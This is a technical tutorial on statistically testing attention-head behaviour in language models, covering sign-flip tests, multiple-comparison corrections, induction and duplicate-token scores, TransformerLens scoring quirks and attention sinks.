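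Outliers can still distort the sign-flip test. If the −0.5 were −40, 129 of the 256 patterns would reach the observed mean, giving a p-value of 0.50, even though seven of the eight differences would still be positive. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is less sensitive to outliers because it replaces the sizes with ranks from 1 to 8 before flipping the signs. Its p-value here would be 25/256, or 0.10. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* uses the Wilcoxon test as a second check on each sign-flip result. Researchers who do the same should choose the main test in advance, because picking the smaller of two p-values raises the false positive rate.

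An extreme difference is also a reason to check the prompt for errors. A name that splits into two tokens could easily produce a jump of 40 points. The researcher should correct any such error and report the correction. If there is no error, the value has to stay in, and the head may be responding strongly to something that appears only in that sentence.

### Normal and bootstrap intervals with few prompts

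A normal interval, with the usual multiplier of 1.96, would run from 1.20 to 3.65 for the original data, which is too narrow. Even if the differences were normally distributed, intervals built this way from eight values would contain the true mean only about 91% of the time, rather than the intended 95%.

The bootstrap has a similar problem. It draws eight values from the observed eight with replacement, computes their mean, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the means as the interval. For these data the interval is roughly 1.3 to 3.6. Resampling can only reuse the eight observed differences, and with eight values the spread of the resampled means is about 6% smaller than the ordinary standard error. If all eight differences were the same, both intervals would shrink to a single point.

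Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals fail. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models of known accuracy and checked whether each interval contained that accuracy. Both normal and bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals comparing two models on the same questions, the closest parallel to test and control prompts, also fell short.

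Bowyer and colleagues simulated answers that are either right or wrong, so their figures don't carry over directly to attention shares. The t interval is also a poor remedy for binary data. In their comparison of two models, it contained the true difference more often, but with few questions it could be more than 100 percentage points wide. Attention shares are continuous, and differences between similar prompts can be close to normal, in which case the t interval works well. However, some heads give nearly all their attention to the target on a few prompts and nearly none on the rest. The t interval is less reliable for these heads because their shares behave much like right and wrong answers.

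### Why 800 tokens are not 800 examples

A researcher could get more data by using longer prompts. Eight passages with 100 repeated tokens each would give 800 differences instead of eight. As with several query positions in one prompt, these differences aren't independent.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the values within a group are. If ρ is 0.1, a tenth of the total variance comes from differences between passages and the rest from differences within them. With *m* tokens in each passage, the variance of the overall mean is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

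1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

This is the design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling. For 100 tokens per passage and ρ = 0.1, it equals 10.9, so the 800 tokens carry as much information as 800/10.9, or about 73, independent tokens. Lengthening the passages to 1,000 tokens each raises this effective sample size only to 79, and no length can raise it above 8/0.1 = 80. Doubling the number of passages would double it.

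Ignoring the correlation would make the standard error 3.3 times too small. A test at the 0.05 level would then reject about 55% of the time even if the head had no preference. Running a sign-flip test on the 800 tokens separately would be just as misleading, because the tokens in one passage tend to change sign together.

Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. It starts with the usual variance and adds the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean for every pair of questions in the same group. When scores in a group are high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The standard error roughly tripled on the reading test mentioned earlier, but grew by factors of only 1.1 and 1.9 on two other benchmarks. Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

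However, the method needs many groups. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely when data were scarce. With eight passages, it is simpler to average the differences within each passage and apply the t interval or the sign-flip test to the eight averages. The extra tokens make each average less noisy, but the sample size is still eight.

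### Prompts from one template

Prompts can be related even if each contributes a single number. A researcher might fill the template "Then [name] met [name] and [name] left" with eight pairs of names and treat the results as eight independent examples. If the head's response depends mainly on the wording the prompts share, the eight results provide little more evidence than one would.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills each one with different names and numbers. Qiu scored a small mathematics model on many random sets of 100 problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary confidence interval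 was about equally wide in both cases, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

The intraclass correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten variants per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The standard deviation should therefore grow by a factor of √7.7 = 2.8, but Qiu measured 3.5 on problems he had not used to estimate the correlation. The measured factor was higher because the comparison sets of 100 templates used up much of the available pool, which made their scores unusually stable. After he corrected for this, the predicted factor was 3.49 and the measured factor was 3.52.

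Qiu also tried a bootstrap that resamples whole templates. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On a programming benchmark where all the tasks in a set came from a single code repository, the equivalent figure was 0%, because no formula can estimate how much sources differ using data from only one.

Eight sentences with different structures therefore provide much more evidence about an attention head than eight versions of one sentence with different words filled in. If a researcher already has 40 prompts from eight templates, the sign-flip test should flip the signs for all prompts from the same template together. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) extends this approach to data grouped in two ways at once, as prompts would be if the same names recurred across templates.

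Tossing a coin for each prompt makes the sign-flip test valid even if all eight prompts come from one template, but a small p-value would then be evidence about that template only.

### A null result on eight prompts

A p-value of 0.30 would not have shown that the head ignores repetition. Hemerik stresses that researchers who fail to reject a null hypothesis are making no claim at all. In the earlier example, 64 prompts gave a power of 67%. Eight prompts would give about 14%, and even that is optimistic because it relies on the normal approximation.

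With four or fewer prompts, the sign-flip test can't reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. Four prompts have 16 sign patterns, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. A one-sided test needs at least five prompts to get below 0.05, and a two-sided test needs at least six. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends the test for comparing training methods over a handful of runs. It treats the test's conservatism at very small samples as an advantage, because the aim is to stop researchers from announcing tiny improvements. That conservatism is a drawback for anyone who wants to show that an effect is absent.

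Showing that an effect is absent requires an equivalence test. The researcher first decides which effects are too small to matter, say anything between −1 and 1 percentage points, and then runs two one-sided tests, which must reject both an effect of −1 or less and an effect of 1 or more. Running each test at the 0.05 level is the same as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies between −1 and 1. With eight prompts and a standard deviation of 1.76 points, a 90% t interval extends 1.18 points on each side of the mean, so it would not fit within that range even if the observed mean were exactly zero.

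### Scanning all 144 heads

So far the researcher has tested one head, chosen in advance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the researcher can compute a difference for each of them from the same eight prompt pairs. As with BERT's 144 heads, about seven would pass at the 0.05 level by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar false positives in a version of BERT with entirely random weights. When the network's internal activity on 300 film-review sentences was correlated with whether the reviews were positive, a number of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests and says that one would probably remove these results.

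The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. Testing each of 144 heads at 0.05/144 ≈ 0.00035 therefore keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below 5%.

With eight prompts, the smallest one-sided p-value of the sign-flip test is 1/256 = 0.0039, more than ten times the Bonferroni cut-off, so no head can pass, however strong its response. Eleven prompts give a minimum of 1/2,048, which is still too large, so the researcher needs at least 12. Holm's method is more powerful than Bonferroni but doesn't help here, because it applies the same cut-off to the smallest p-value. A head could pass a t-test with eight prompts if its t statistic were at least 5.75, but the p-value would then depend on the far tail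 of the t distribution, where a small departure from normality matters most.

The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the heads it selects. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/144, and selects the first *k* heads. With eight prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/256, so *k* has to be at least 12. Twelve heads with all eight differences positive would be enough, but if the best p-values were 2/256, it would take 23 heads. The procedure therefore selects either no heads or at least 12, so a model with only three strong repeated-token heads would seem to have none.

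These limits disappear quickly as samples grow. *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children* (2026) reports sign-flip tests on brain responses from 16 children, followed by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With 16 participants, the two-sided p-value can be as small as 1/32,768, which is low enough to pass even a Bonferroni correction for 144 tests.

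### The maximum-statistic test

The minimum p-value is an obstacle for Bonferroni because the correction considers each head on its own and assumes the worst about how the heads are related. A method that the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published in 1993, known as maxT, uses the data from all heads at once. Combined with sign flips, it works as follows:

1. For every prompt pair and every head, compute the difference between test and control prompt. This gives a table with 8 rows and 144 columns.
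2. Compute the mean of each column. These are the observed statistics.
3. Choose a plus or minus sign for each of the eight rows, and multiply all 144 entries in a row by its sign.
4. Recompute the 144 means and write down only the largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all 256 sign patterns, including the one that changes nothing.
6. For each head, count how many of the 256 maxima are at least as large as its observed mean, and divide by 256. This is the head's adjusted p-value.
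7. Select the heads with an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less.

A smaller case with three prompts and three heads shows the arithmetic. Suppose that head A has differences of 4, 3 and 5, head B has 2, −1 and 1, and head C has −3, 2 and 1. Sums work as well as means here, because every head has the same number of prompts:

| Signs of the three prompts | Head A | Head B | Head C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
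| + + + (observed) | 12 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| + + − | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| + − + | 6 | 4 | −4 | 6 |
| − + + | 4 | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| + − − | −4 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| − + − | −6 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| − − + | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| − − − | −12 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the eight maxima reaches head A's observed sum of 12, so head A's adjusted p-value is 1/8. Its uncorrected p-value is also 1/8, which Bonferroni would have multiplied by three. Seven of the maxima reach head B's sum of 2, so head B's adjusted p-value is 7/8, compared with 3/8 if the researcher had tested it alone.

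With eight prompts and 144 heads, the adjusted p-value can also be as low as 1/256. A head will reach that minimum if its attention share rises by about 40 points in every prompt and no other head moves by more than a few points. This is because reversing the change in even one prompt lowers the head's mean to about 30.

The familywise error rate stays below 5% because a head with no real effect produces a false positive only if its mean exceeds a cut-off based on the largest of all 144 means. If no head responds to repetition, the observed maximum is equally likely to take any rank among the 256 maxima. If some heads do respond, their flipped values can only raise the cut-off for the others. To recover some of the lost power, the researcher can remove the selected heads and repeat the procedure on the rest.

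All heads must get the same sign within a prompt, because heads often react to the same features of a sentence and joint flipping preserves these correlations. If 20 heads had nearly identical differences, they would contribute about as much to the maximum as one head, while Bonferroni would count all 20. Hemerik explains that this is why resampling methods can be much more powerful than Holm's method when tests are strongly related. The coin toss also justifies joint flipping, since one toss decides which name a sentence repeats for every head in the model.

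The choice of statistic can decide the result. If the other 143 heads have no preference, vary independently, and have the same standard deviation as the head in the opening example, the largest mean will exceed about 2.1 in 5% of cases. The example head, with its mean of 2.43, would then pass. But if just one of the other heads had a standard deviation of 5 points, its mean would exceed 2.43 about 8% of the time, and the example head would fail. Using t statistics instead puts all heads on the same scale. *Estimating measures of information processing during cognitive tasks* (2026) does this for brain regions, using sign flips and the largest t statistic over all regions. But with only eight prompts, some heads will have a large t statistic merely because their eight differences happen to be close together. For 144 independent heads the cut-off would be around 5.7, so the example head, with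 a t statistic of 3.9, would fail.

A researcher can avoid most of this loss by writing more prompts. After scanning all heads on the first eight prompts, they can choose the most promising head and test it alone on eight new ones, where a p-value of 0.05 is enough. If they test three heads instead, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.017, and eight prompts can give a p-value below that (4/256 = 0.016). The first eight prompts can't count towards the second test, because the researcher used them to choose the heads.

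### Other kinds of searching

Taking the maximum also corrects for trying several measures or cut-offs. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports on 192 heads of the open model Gemma 4 31B. The four heads whose removal did the most damage on certain tasks all ranked among the top 38 on a score for copying text. The probability that four randomly chosen heads would all do so is 0.0013. To allow for other scores and cut-offs that the researchers could have used, the analysis shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times and took the best result across all these options each time. This raised the p-value tenfold, to 0.013. The p-value also depends on which heads are included. A fifth head met the same removal criterion but ranked only 114th for copying. Counting it as a failure gives a p-value of 0.006 before any allowance for other scores and cut-offs.

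Researchers who search sparse-autoencoder features have far more candidates to test. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to sentiment in film reviews in Pythia-70M, a small language model. He took the 512 most active of 32,768 features and made a synthetic "knockoff" of each, which imitates its correlations with the other features but uses no information about sentiment. A feature counts as a discovery only if it is sufficiently more useful than its knockoff for predicting sentiment. The method selected 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

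Some of the other 75% may carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that none do, because a feature can also miss the cut-off when the data are too noisy or another feature carries the same information. The 10% target limits the average proportion of false selections over many repetitions of the study, so more than 13 of these 129 could be false. That limit depends on the knockoffs being good imitations of the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but sparse features are exactly zero on many inputs, so the real error rate could be higher than 10%.

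## Induction and duplicate-token scores on repeated random tokens

The test of head 0 in layer 3 used sentences about people, but researchers who want to label every head in a model usually use more artificial input. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, repeated the block four times, and put a start token (which marks the beginning of a text) in front. They scored each head by its average attention to certain positions over 10 such sequences.

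Random tokens remove several other explanations for why a head attends to an earlier token. The block has no grammar or topic that could make an earlier copy relevant. Word frequency matters less because Olsson and colleagues left out the most common and least common tokens. They were also concerned about heads that attend to any earlier token that would be a plausible continuation. In ordinary text, a head might attend from "Barack" to an earlier "Obama" because the two words often go together, even if "Barack" had not appeared before. In a random block, no continuation is more plausible than another, so only the repetition can guide the head's attention.

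### Three targets for one token

With a block of four tokens and one repetition, the sequence is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |

At the second B (position 6), a previous-token head attends to the A just before it (position 5). A duplicate-token head attends to the first B (position 2). An induction head attends to the C that followed the first B (position 3), and C is also the correct prediction for position 7.

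For a block of *N* tokens repeated once, the scores are averages of the attention weight A(i, j) over the query positions *i* in the second copy, from N + 1 to 2N:

- previous-token score = average of A(i, i − 1)
- duplicate-token score = average of A(i, i − N)
- induction score = average of A(i, i − N + 1)

Each query position has one target, so all three scores have the same chance level under uniform attention, which is the average of 1/i over the positions i in the second copy. For a block of 50 tokens, this is the average of 1/51, 1/52 and so on up to 1/100, or about 1.4%. A score of 0.30 here is more than twenty times the chance level.

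The induction target is harder for a head to find than the duplicate-token target. At position 6, a head can find the first B by comparing tokens, but nothing in the token C links it to B. In the circuit that Olsson and colleagues describe, a previous-token head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token to the next position. The vector at position 3 then records that the previous token was B, and the induction head matches this record with the B at position 6. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that previous-token heads formed before induction heads as a two-layer model trained, the order this circuit requires.

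Position can still explain a high score when the tokens are random. With a block of 50, every induction target lies 49 places back, so a head that always attended 49 places back would get a perfect score without comparing any tokens. Varying the block length would expose such a head, and so would a control sequence made of two different random blocks. The researcher measures the same positions in both the repeated and control sequences and subtracts the control score from the repeated score. As with the names in the earlier design, a coin toss can decide which of the two blocks comes second. Ten pairs of sequences then give ten differences for a sign-flip test, however many query positions each sequence has.

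Blocks can also contain accidental repeats. If a researcher draws 50 tokens with equal probability from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 2.4% of blocks will contain the same token twice. These blocks are rare enough to ignore or redraw.

### One name for several measurements

Olsson and colleagues call the induction score the prefix-matching score and describe it inconsistently. In their definition, the head attends to "the token which induction would suggest comes next", which for the second B is the C at position 3. To compute the score, they say to average the attention to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Taken literally, this is the A at position 1, because A preceded the earlier B. In the same appendix, they also describe an induction head as one that attends to previous instances of the present token, which would be the B at position 2. They clearly mean position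 3, since the paper is about heads that find what came next last time, but a programmer who relied on only one of these descriptions could easily measure something else.

One developer trying to reproduce the result in GPT-2 small computed a duplicate-token score and labeled it an induction score, because the code subtracted the block length from the query position without adding 1. The automated tests contained the same mistake, so they passed, and in the first release the developer claimed to have found all five known induction heads. The developer noticed the error only when working through an example in prose. With the correct target, the five heads scored between 0.81 and 0.93, and the next-highest head scored 0.55.

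The number of copies also changes the scale of the score. In the fourth copy of a block, each token has three earlier copies and therefore three induction targets, and a head can't give a weight of 1 to each of them. With four copies of 25 tokens, 75 query positions have 150 targets in total. If a researcher averages over every pair of query and target, a head that gives all its attention to induction targets scores 75/150 = 0.5. Summing the weights on each query position's targets before averaging would give the same head a score of 1.

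Other researchers have changed the input or the weights. Adler and colleagues use a start token and a random block that appears twice, which avoids the problem of multiple targets. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, make their random blocks by shuffling the tokens of a real document, to avoid tokens the model hardly saw in training. But a shuffled document still contains "the" and the comma many times, so some tokens have several earlier copies even within the first block.

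To account for how much each position contributes to the head's output, Feucht and colleagues also multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the start token, where the value vector has length 0.1, and 0.20 to the induction target, where it has length 1. The products are 0.08 and 0.20, so the weighted attention to the target is 0.20/0.28, or 0.71, compared with an ordinary induction score of 0.20.

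*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for browsing attention heads and applies it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its induction score uses the same target as the prefix-matching score, the tokens that follow earlier copies of the current token, but is computed on ordinary text. The score therefore measures how strongly a head performs literal induction on the text the model normally reads, though the head may also attend to those tokens for other reasons.

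| Source | Text | What the score averages |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 random tokens repeated four times | Attention weights |
| Adler and colleagues | A random block that appears twice | Attention weights |
| Feucht and colleagues | Shuffled tokens from a real document, repeated | Weights multiplied by value length, from the last position only |
| Luger and colleagues | Ordinary text | Attention weights |

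A head may rank high on all four, but a value of 0.4 on one can't be compared with 0.4 on another.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that both attends strongly to the induction target and copies, meaning that its output raises the model's score for the token it attends to. They measured copying on a separate set of random tokens and found that heads with high prefix-matching scores also tended to have high copying scores. They later regretted leaving the start token out of the copying sequences, because some heads that match prefixes on real text get unusually low scores without it.

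### How TransformerLens scores a head

Many researchers compute these scores with existing code, such as the head detector in TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining the inside of language models. The detector scores every head as a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head. For each type, it builds a grid with the same rows and columns as the attention matrix, with a 1 at every target and a 0 everywhere else. For the sequence A B C D A B C D, the only 1 in row 6 of the induction grid is in column 3.

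TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector* module offers two measures of how well a head matches the grid. The default, "mul", multiplies the attention matrix and the grid entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the sum of the attention matrix's entries. The result is the fraction of the head's total attention that falls on targets.

That total includes the first copy of the block, where tokens have no earlier copy and so no induction target. With a start token and a block of 50 tokens that appears twice, the text has 101 query positions, but only 50 have an induction target. Even a perfect induction head therefore scores 50/101, or about 0.50, whereas the formula above would give it 1. The score also falls if a researcher adds unrelated text at the beginning, even if the head behaves the same way in the repeated part.

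The other measure, "abs", adds up the absolute differences between the attention matrix and the grid, divides by the number of query positions, and subtracts the result from 1. TransformerLens recommends it for precise work, because a user can predict, for example, 0.2 of the attention on one token and 0.8 on another. For grids of zeros and ones, though, it adds nothing to the default. Consider a query position with *k* targets and an attention share of *a*. The weights outside the target set differ from 0 by a total of 1 − a, and the weights on the targets fall short of 1 by a total of k − a. The sum is 1 + k − 2a. Averaging over query positions and subtracting from 1 gives

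abs score = 2 × mul score − average number of targets per query position.

On a given text, the last term is the same for every head, so both measures rank the heads in the same order. But the scores can be misread. On a text made of a start token and four copies of a 25-token block, a head that gives all its attention to induction targets whenever they exist has an abs score of exactly 0, although the documentation describes 1 as a perfect match and −1 as a perfect mismatch.

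Excluding the first token has a much larger effect. Many heads give most of their attention to the start token, and the detector has an option to exclude it from the comparison. The table shows three invented heads on the 101-token text. All three attend only to the start token until the second copy begins. From then on, the first attends only to induction targets, the second gives 15% to the target, 80% to the start token and 5% to other tokens, and the third still attends only to the start token.

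| Attention to the target in the second copy | mul | mul without first token | abs | abs without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.07 | 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | −0.50 | 0.50 |

With the default measure, excluding the first token divides a head's attention to the target by its remaining attention. The middle head rises from 0.07 to 0.75 because it gives most of its remaining attention to the target. The higher score fairly describes where that attention goes, but a head with only 0.1% of its attention left could score just as high. With the abs measure, the exclusion drops the first column without rescaling, so a head that never attends to an induction target gets 0.50. A perfect induction head gets the same score if the first token is included. An abs score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states whether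 it includes the first token.

According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), if a user passes a list of prompts and the name of a head type, the function calls itself once for each prompt but does not pass on the user's options. It then returns the default score, which includes the first token, without warning. Calling the function separately for each prompt and averaging the results avoids the problem. The function also accepts text rather than token IDs, so random tokens must be converted to text and back. If two of them merge into one token in the process, every later position shifts.

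### Where to draw the line

All of these scores are matters of degree. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum, with a clear subset of heads scoring far above chance. The distribution was less sharp in their larger models than in their small ones, so the choice of cut-off matters more in the larger models.

A percentile is a poor threshold for identifying induction heads. If a researcher counts every head above the 95th percentile, a model with 144 heads will appear to have about seven induction heads whether or not any head does induction. A list of the top *k* heads has the same flaw, because any model with at least *k* heads will fill it. Feucht and colleagues, for example, list the 16 heads of each kind that score highest for their effect on the model's predictions. A fixed number is convenient for comparing two kinds of head within a model, as they do, but their lists can't show how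 many induction heads the model has.

Comparing each head's score with a baseline, and setting a minimum ratio, at least makes it possible to find no heads of a given type. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, screens all the heads of a model with 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random pair A B in the filler and ends with a second A, and the induction target is the B. Xu defines a head's selectivity as its attention to the target positions divided by 1/(T − k), where *T* is the number of tokens in the context and *k* is the number of targets. A head needs a selectivity of at least 30 to get a label such as "induction" or "previous-token", at least 50 to count as part of the induction circuit, and at least 100 to count as part of the previous-token circuit.

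A head can give at most all of its attention to the targets, so dividing by 1/(T − k) gives a selectivity of at most T − k, which is 255 for 256 tokens and one target. Several of the values Xu reports are far above this limit, including 681 for an induction head in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model and 98 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B.

The printed formula therefore can't be the one that produced these numbers. In a detailed study of a smaller model, Xu instead divides by the head's measured attention to an average non-target position. For a head that gives a share *a* to the target, that ratio is

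a / ((1 − a)/(T − k)),

which has no upper limit, because the denominator approaches zero as *a* approaches 1. Xu also mentions that baseline attention values in one early, barely trained model were too small for the usual 16-bit number format. A baseline of 1/255 would have been no problem for that format, so this too suggests a measured baseline. The two formulas imply these attention shares for 256 tokens and one target:

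| Selectivity | Share under the printed formula | Share under the measured ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (cut-off for a label) | 12% | 11% |
| 50 (cut-off for the induction circuit) | 20% | 16% |
| 203 (strongest induction head, Pythia 410M) | 80% | 44% |
| 681 (strongest induction head, 124M model) | impossible | 73% |
| 27,776 (previous-token head, 124M model) | impossible | 99.1% |
| 98 million (previous-token head, Pythia 1B) | impossible | 99.9997% |

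The cut-offs mean roughly the same under both formulas, so the mistake probably has little effect on which heads pass, but it greatly affects comparisons between strong heads. The previous-token heads that Xu singles out in Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M have selectivities of 81,792 and 23,634. The first is more than three times the second, but the corresponding attention shares are 99.7% and 98.9%. Averaging such ratios makes the problem worse because one head can dominate the mean. Xu reports a mean selectivity of 5,791 for the five heads that one ranking method puts first in the 124M model, and a single head with a selectivity of 27,776 accounts for about 96% of that mean.

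Selectivity also depends on the length of the text. Under the printed formula, a head that gives 20% of its attention to the target has a selectivity of 51 in a 256-token text and 20 in a 101-token text. The same head would therefore pass the induction cut-off on the longer text but miss even the lower cut-off on the shorter one. No head could reach a selectivity of 30 on the eight-token sequence A B C D A B C D.

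A head can also pass the cut-off for more than one type. Head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target, which correspond to about 53% and 33% of its attention under the measured ratio. If each head gets only the label with the highest selectivity, this head is labelled a first-token head and left out of the list of induction heads. In three larger models with about a billion active parameters each, between 54% and 78% of all heads get the first-token label. For such models, Xu recommends scoring all heads for the pattern of interest and ignoring their labels.

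Xu's own noise floor is a better guide to whether a head responds at all. It comes from computing the selectivity for a random position in place of the induction target, 500 times for each model, and taking the 99th percentile. If no head preferred the induction target, about 1% of heads should exceed it. The counts in the third column follow from the percentages that Xu reports (OLMo and OLMoE are two other open models):

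| Model | Heads | Above the noise floor | Selectivity of at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 71 | 11 |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 33 | 3 |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 12 | 3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 70 | 4 |

Pythia 1B has 33 "induction heads" if the term means heads with any detectable preference for the target, but only 3 if the preference must be strong. Xu chose 50 by removing heads and measuring the model's accuracy, which is a different kind of evidence from attention. If a paper reports every head's attention share, along with the chance level and the length of the text, readers can apply their own cut-off.

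### What the scores miss

An induction score on random tokens only counts exact copies. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a test of how well exact matching describes an induction head. In two-layer models, he and his colleagues replaced the head's attention with an idealised pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact induction targets. This recovered about 65% of the prediction quality that the model lost without the head. Adding a pattern that looks one token further back, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered another 10%. For the previous-token head, the idealised pattern recovered 99%. Exact targets therefore describe the previous-token head almost completely but the induction head only partially, even in very small models.

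Luger and colleagues found that in Claude Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One of these looser heads matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break. This is induction on the "ee" sound instead of on a repeated token, and the induction score does not count it because "gleam" does not appear earlier. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, family relations such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Luger and colleagues still use the induction score to find candidate heads, but they warn that it does not track this looser kind of induction.

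**Whole words.** Many words consist of several tokens, and a block of random tokens contains no such words, so Feucht and colleagues added some. Each of their prompts consists of random tokens, a name or phrase of two to five tokens, and the same random tokens again. At the last token of the repeated block, an ordinary induction head should attend to the first token of the phrase, because that token followed the block the first time. Feucht and colleagues also measured attention to the phrase's last token, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole phrase.

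In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, they found two largely separate groups of heads. Some raise the probability of the next random token and tend to attend to the first token of what follows. Others raise the probability of a phrase's second token before the model has produced the first, which suggests they carry the whole phrase, and tend to attend to the phrase's end. Across all heads, the correlation between effect and attention was 0.63 for copying single tokens and 0.44 for copying phrases. A few heads copy both single tokens and phrases. Some phrase-copying heads scored up to 0.20 on the ordinary induction target, which is well above chance but low enough for a strict cut-off to exclude them.

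The score for phrases can also miss relevant attention. If the model predicts "windowpane" from the tokens "window" and "p", a head can already get the meaning from "p", so its attention may spread over several tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest this as a reason why attention to the last token was lower overall.

**Behaviour on natural text.** Adler and colleagues measured how far heads depart from their average behaviour on different kinds of prompt. Besides predicting a head's attention from its averages over a large collection of texts, they predict its output. The deviation is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the actual and the predicted output, so it is 0 if both vectors point in the same direction. Averaged over all heads, the deviations were:

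| Prompts | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 random tokens, then part of the same sequence again | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Five examples of a task, such as naming opposites, then a new case | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Random tokens without repetition | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Repeated random tokens thus push heads further from their usual behaviour than ordinary text does, and the gap is much wider in GPT-2 than in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Random tokens also change attention without any repetition. In GPT-2, the part of the deviation due to unusual attention was 0.22 for unrepeated random tokens and 0.18 for ordinary text. Adler and colleagues attribute this to the random tokens being unlike the text they used to compute the averages. A fair control for a repeated random block is therefore another random block, not English text.

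They also tried a compromise, repeating real passages of 128 tokens. Across 500 such texts, the deviation in GPT-2 rose sharply where the second copy began, and it rose most in head 1 of layer 5, a known induction head. With real passages, meaning and grammar could again explain the result, but the same token in the first copy can serve as a control for each token in the second.

The induction score also provides little information about heads that use context in other ways. In 19 snapshots of Pythia-160m from different points in training, Adler and colleagues compared each head's induction score with its deviation on ordinary text. The correlation across the 144 heads was indistinguishable from zero early on, reached 0.71 when induction heads formed, and later declined. They attribute the decline to other heads that began to depend on context without doing induction. Of the 20 GPT-2 heads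 with the largest deviations, three are induction heads, five carry names to the end of a sentence, and five carry information about position.

One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from each line break to the previous one, which is a duplicate-token pattern. Luger and colleagues found that the same head also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", which are both previous-token patterns. On ordinary text, the head could get a moderate score for both types. On random tokens without line breaks or split words, it might score low on both, because nothing would trigger any of its three behaviours.

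A clear result on constructed prompts may also cover only part of what a head does. Luger and colleagues suspected that another head avoids matching places with their own country. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a rate that high, although all 185 sentences share one template. But when they returned to the ordinary texts on which the head was most active, many examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some were not about places at all.

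## Attention to the first token and to long runs of one token

Many heads give most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text, which makes that token an attention sink. Sinks interfere with tests for repetition because a long run of one token can also become a sink, and because any change in the attention on a sink changes the weights on the other tokens.

### The size of attention sinks

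Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, ran 170 prompts through Meta's open Llama 3.1 models and counted the heads whose average attention weight on the start token was above 0.8. These made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in the smallest model, 73% of 5,120 in the middle one and 78% of 16,128 in the largest. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which is smaller and newer, behaves similarly. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that 60% of its heads exceed a lower cut-off of 0.4 over all layers, and 75% do from layer 16 on.

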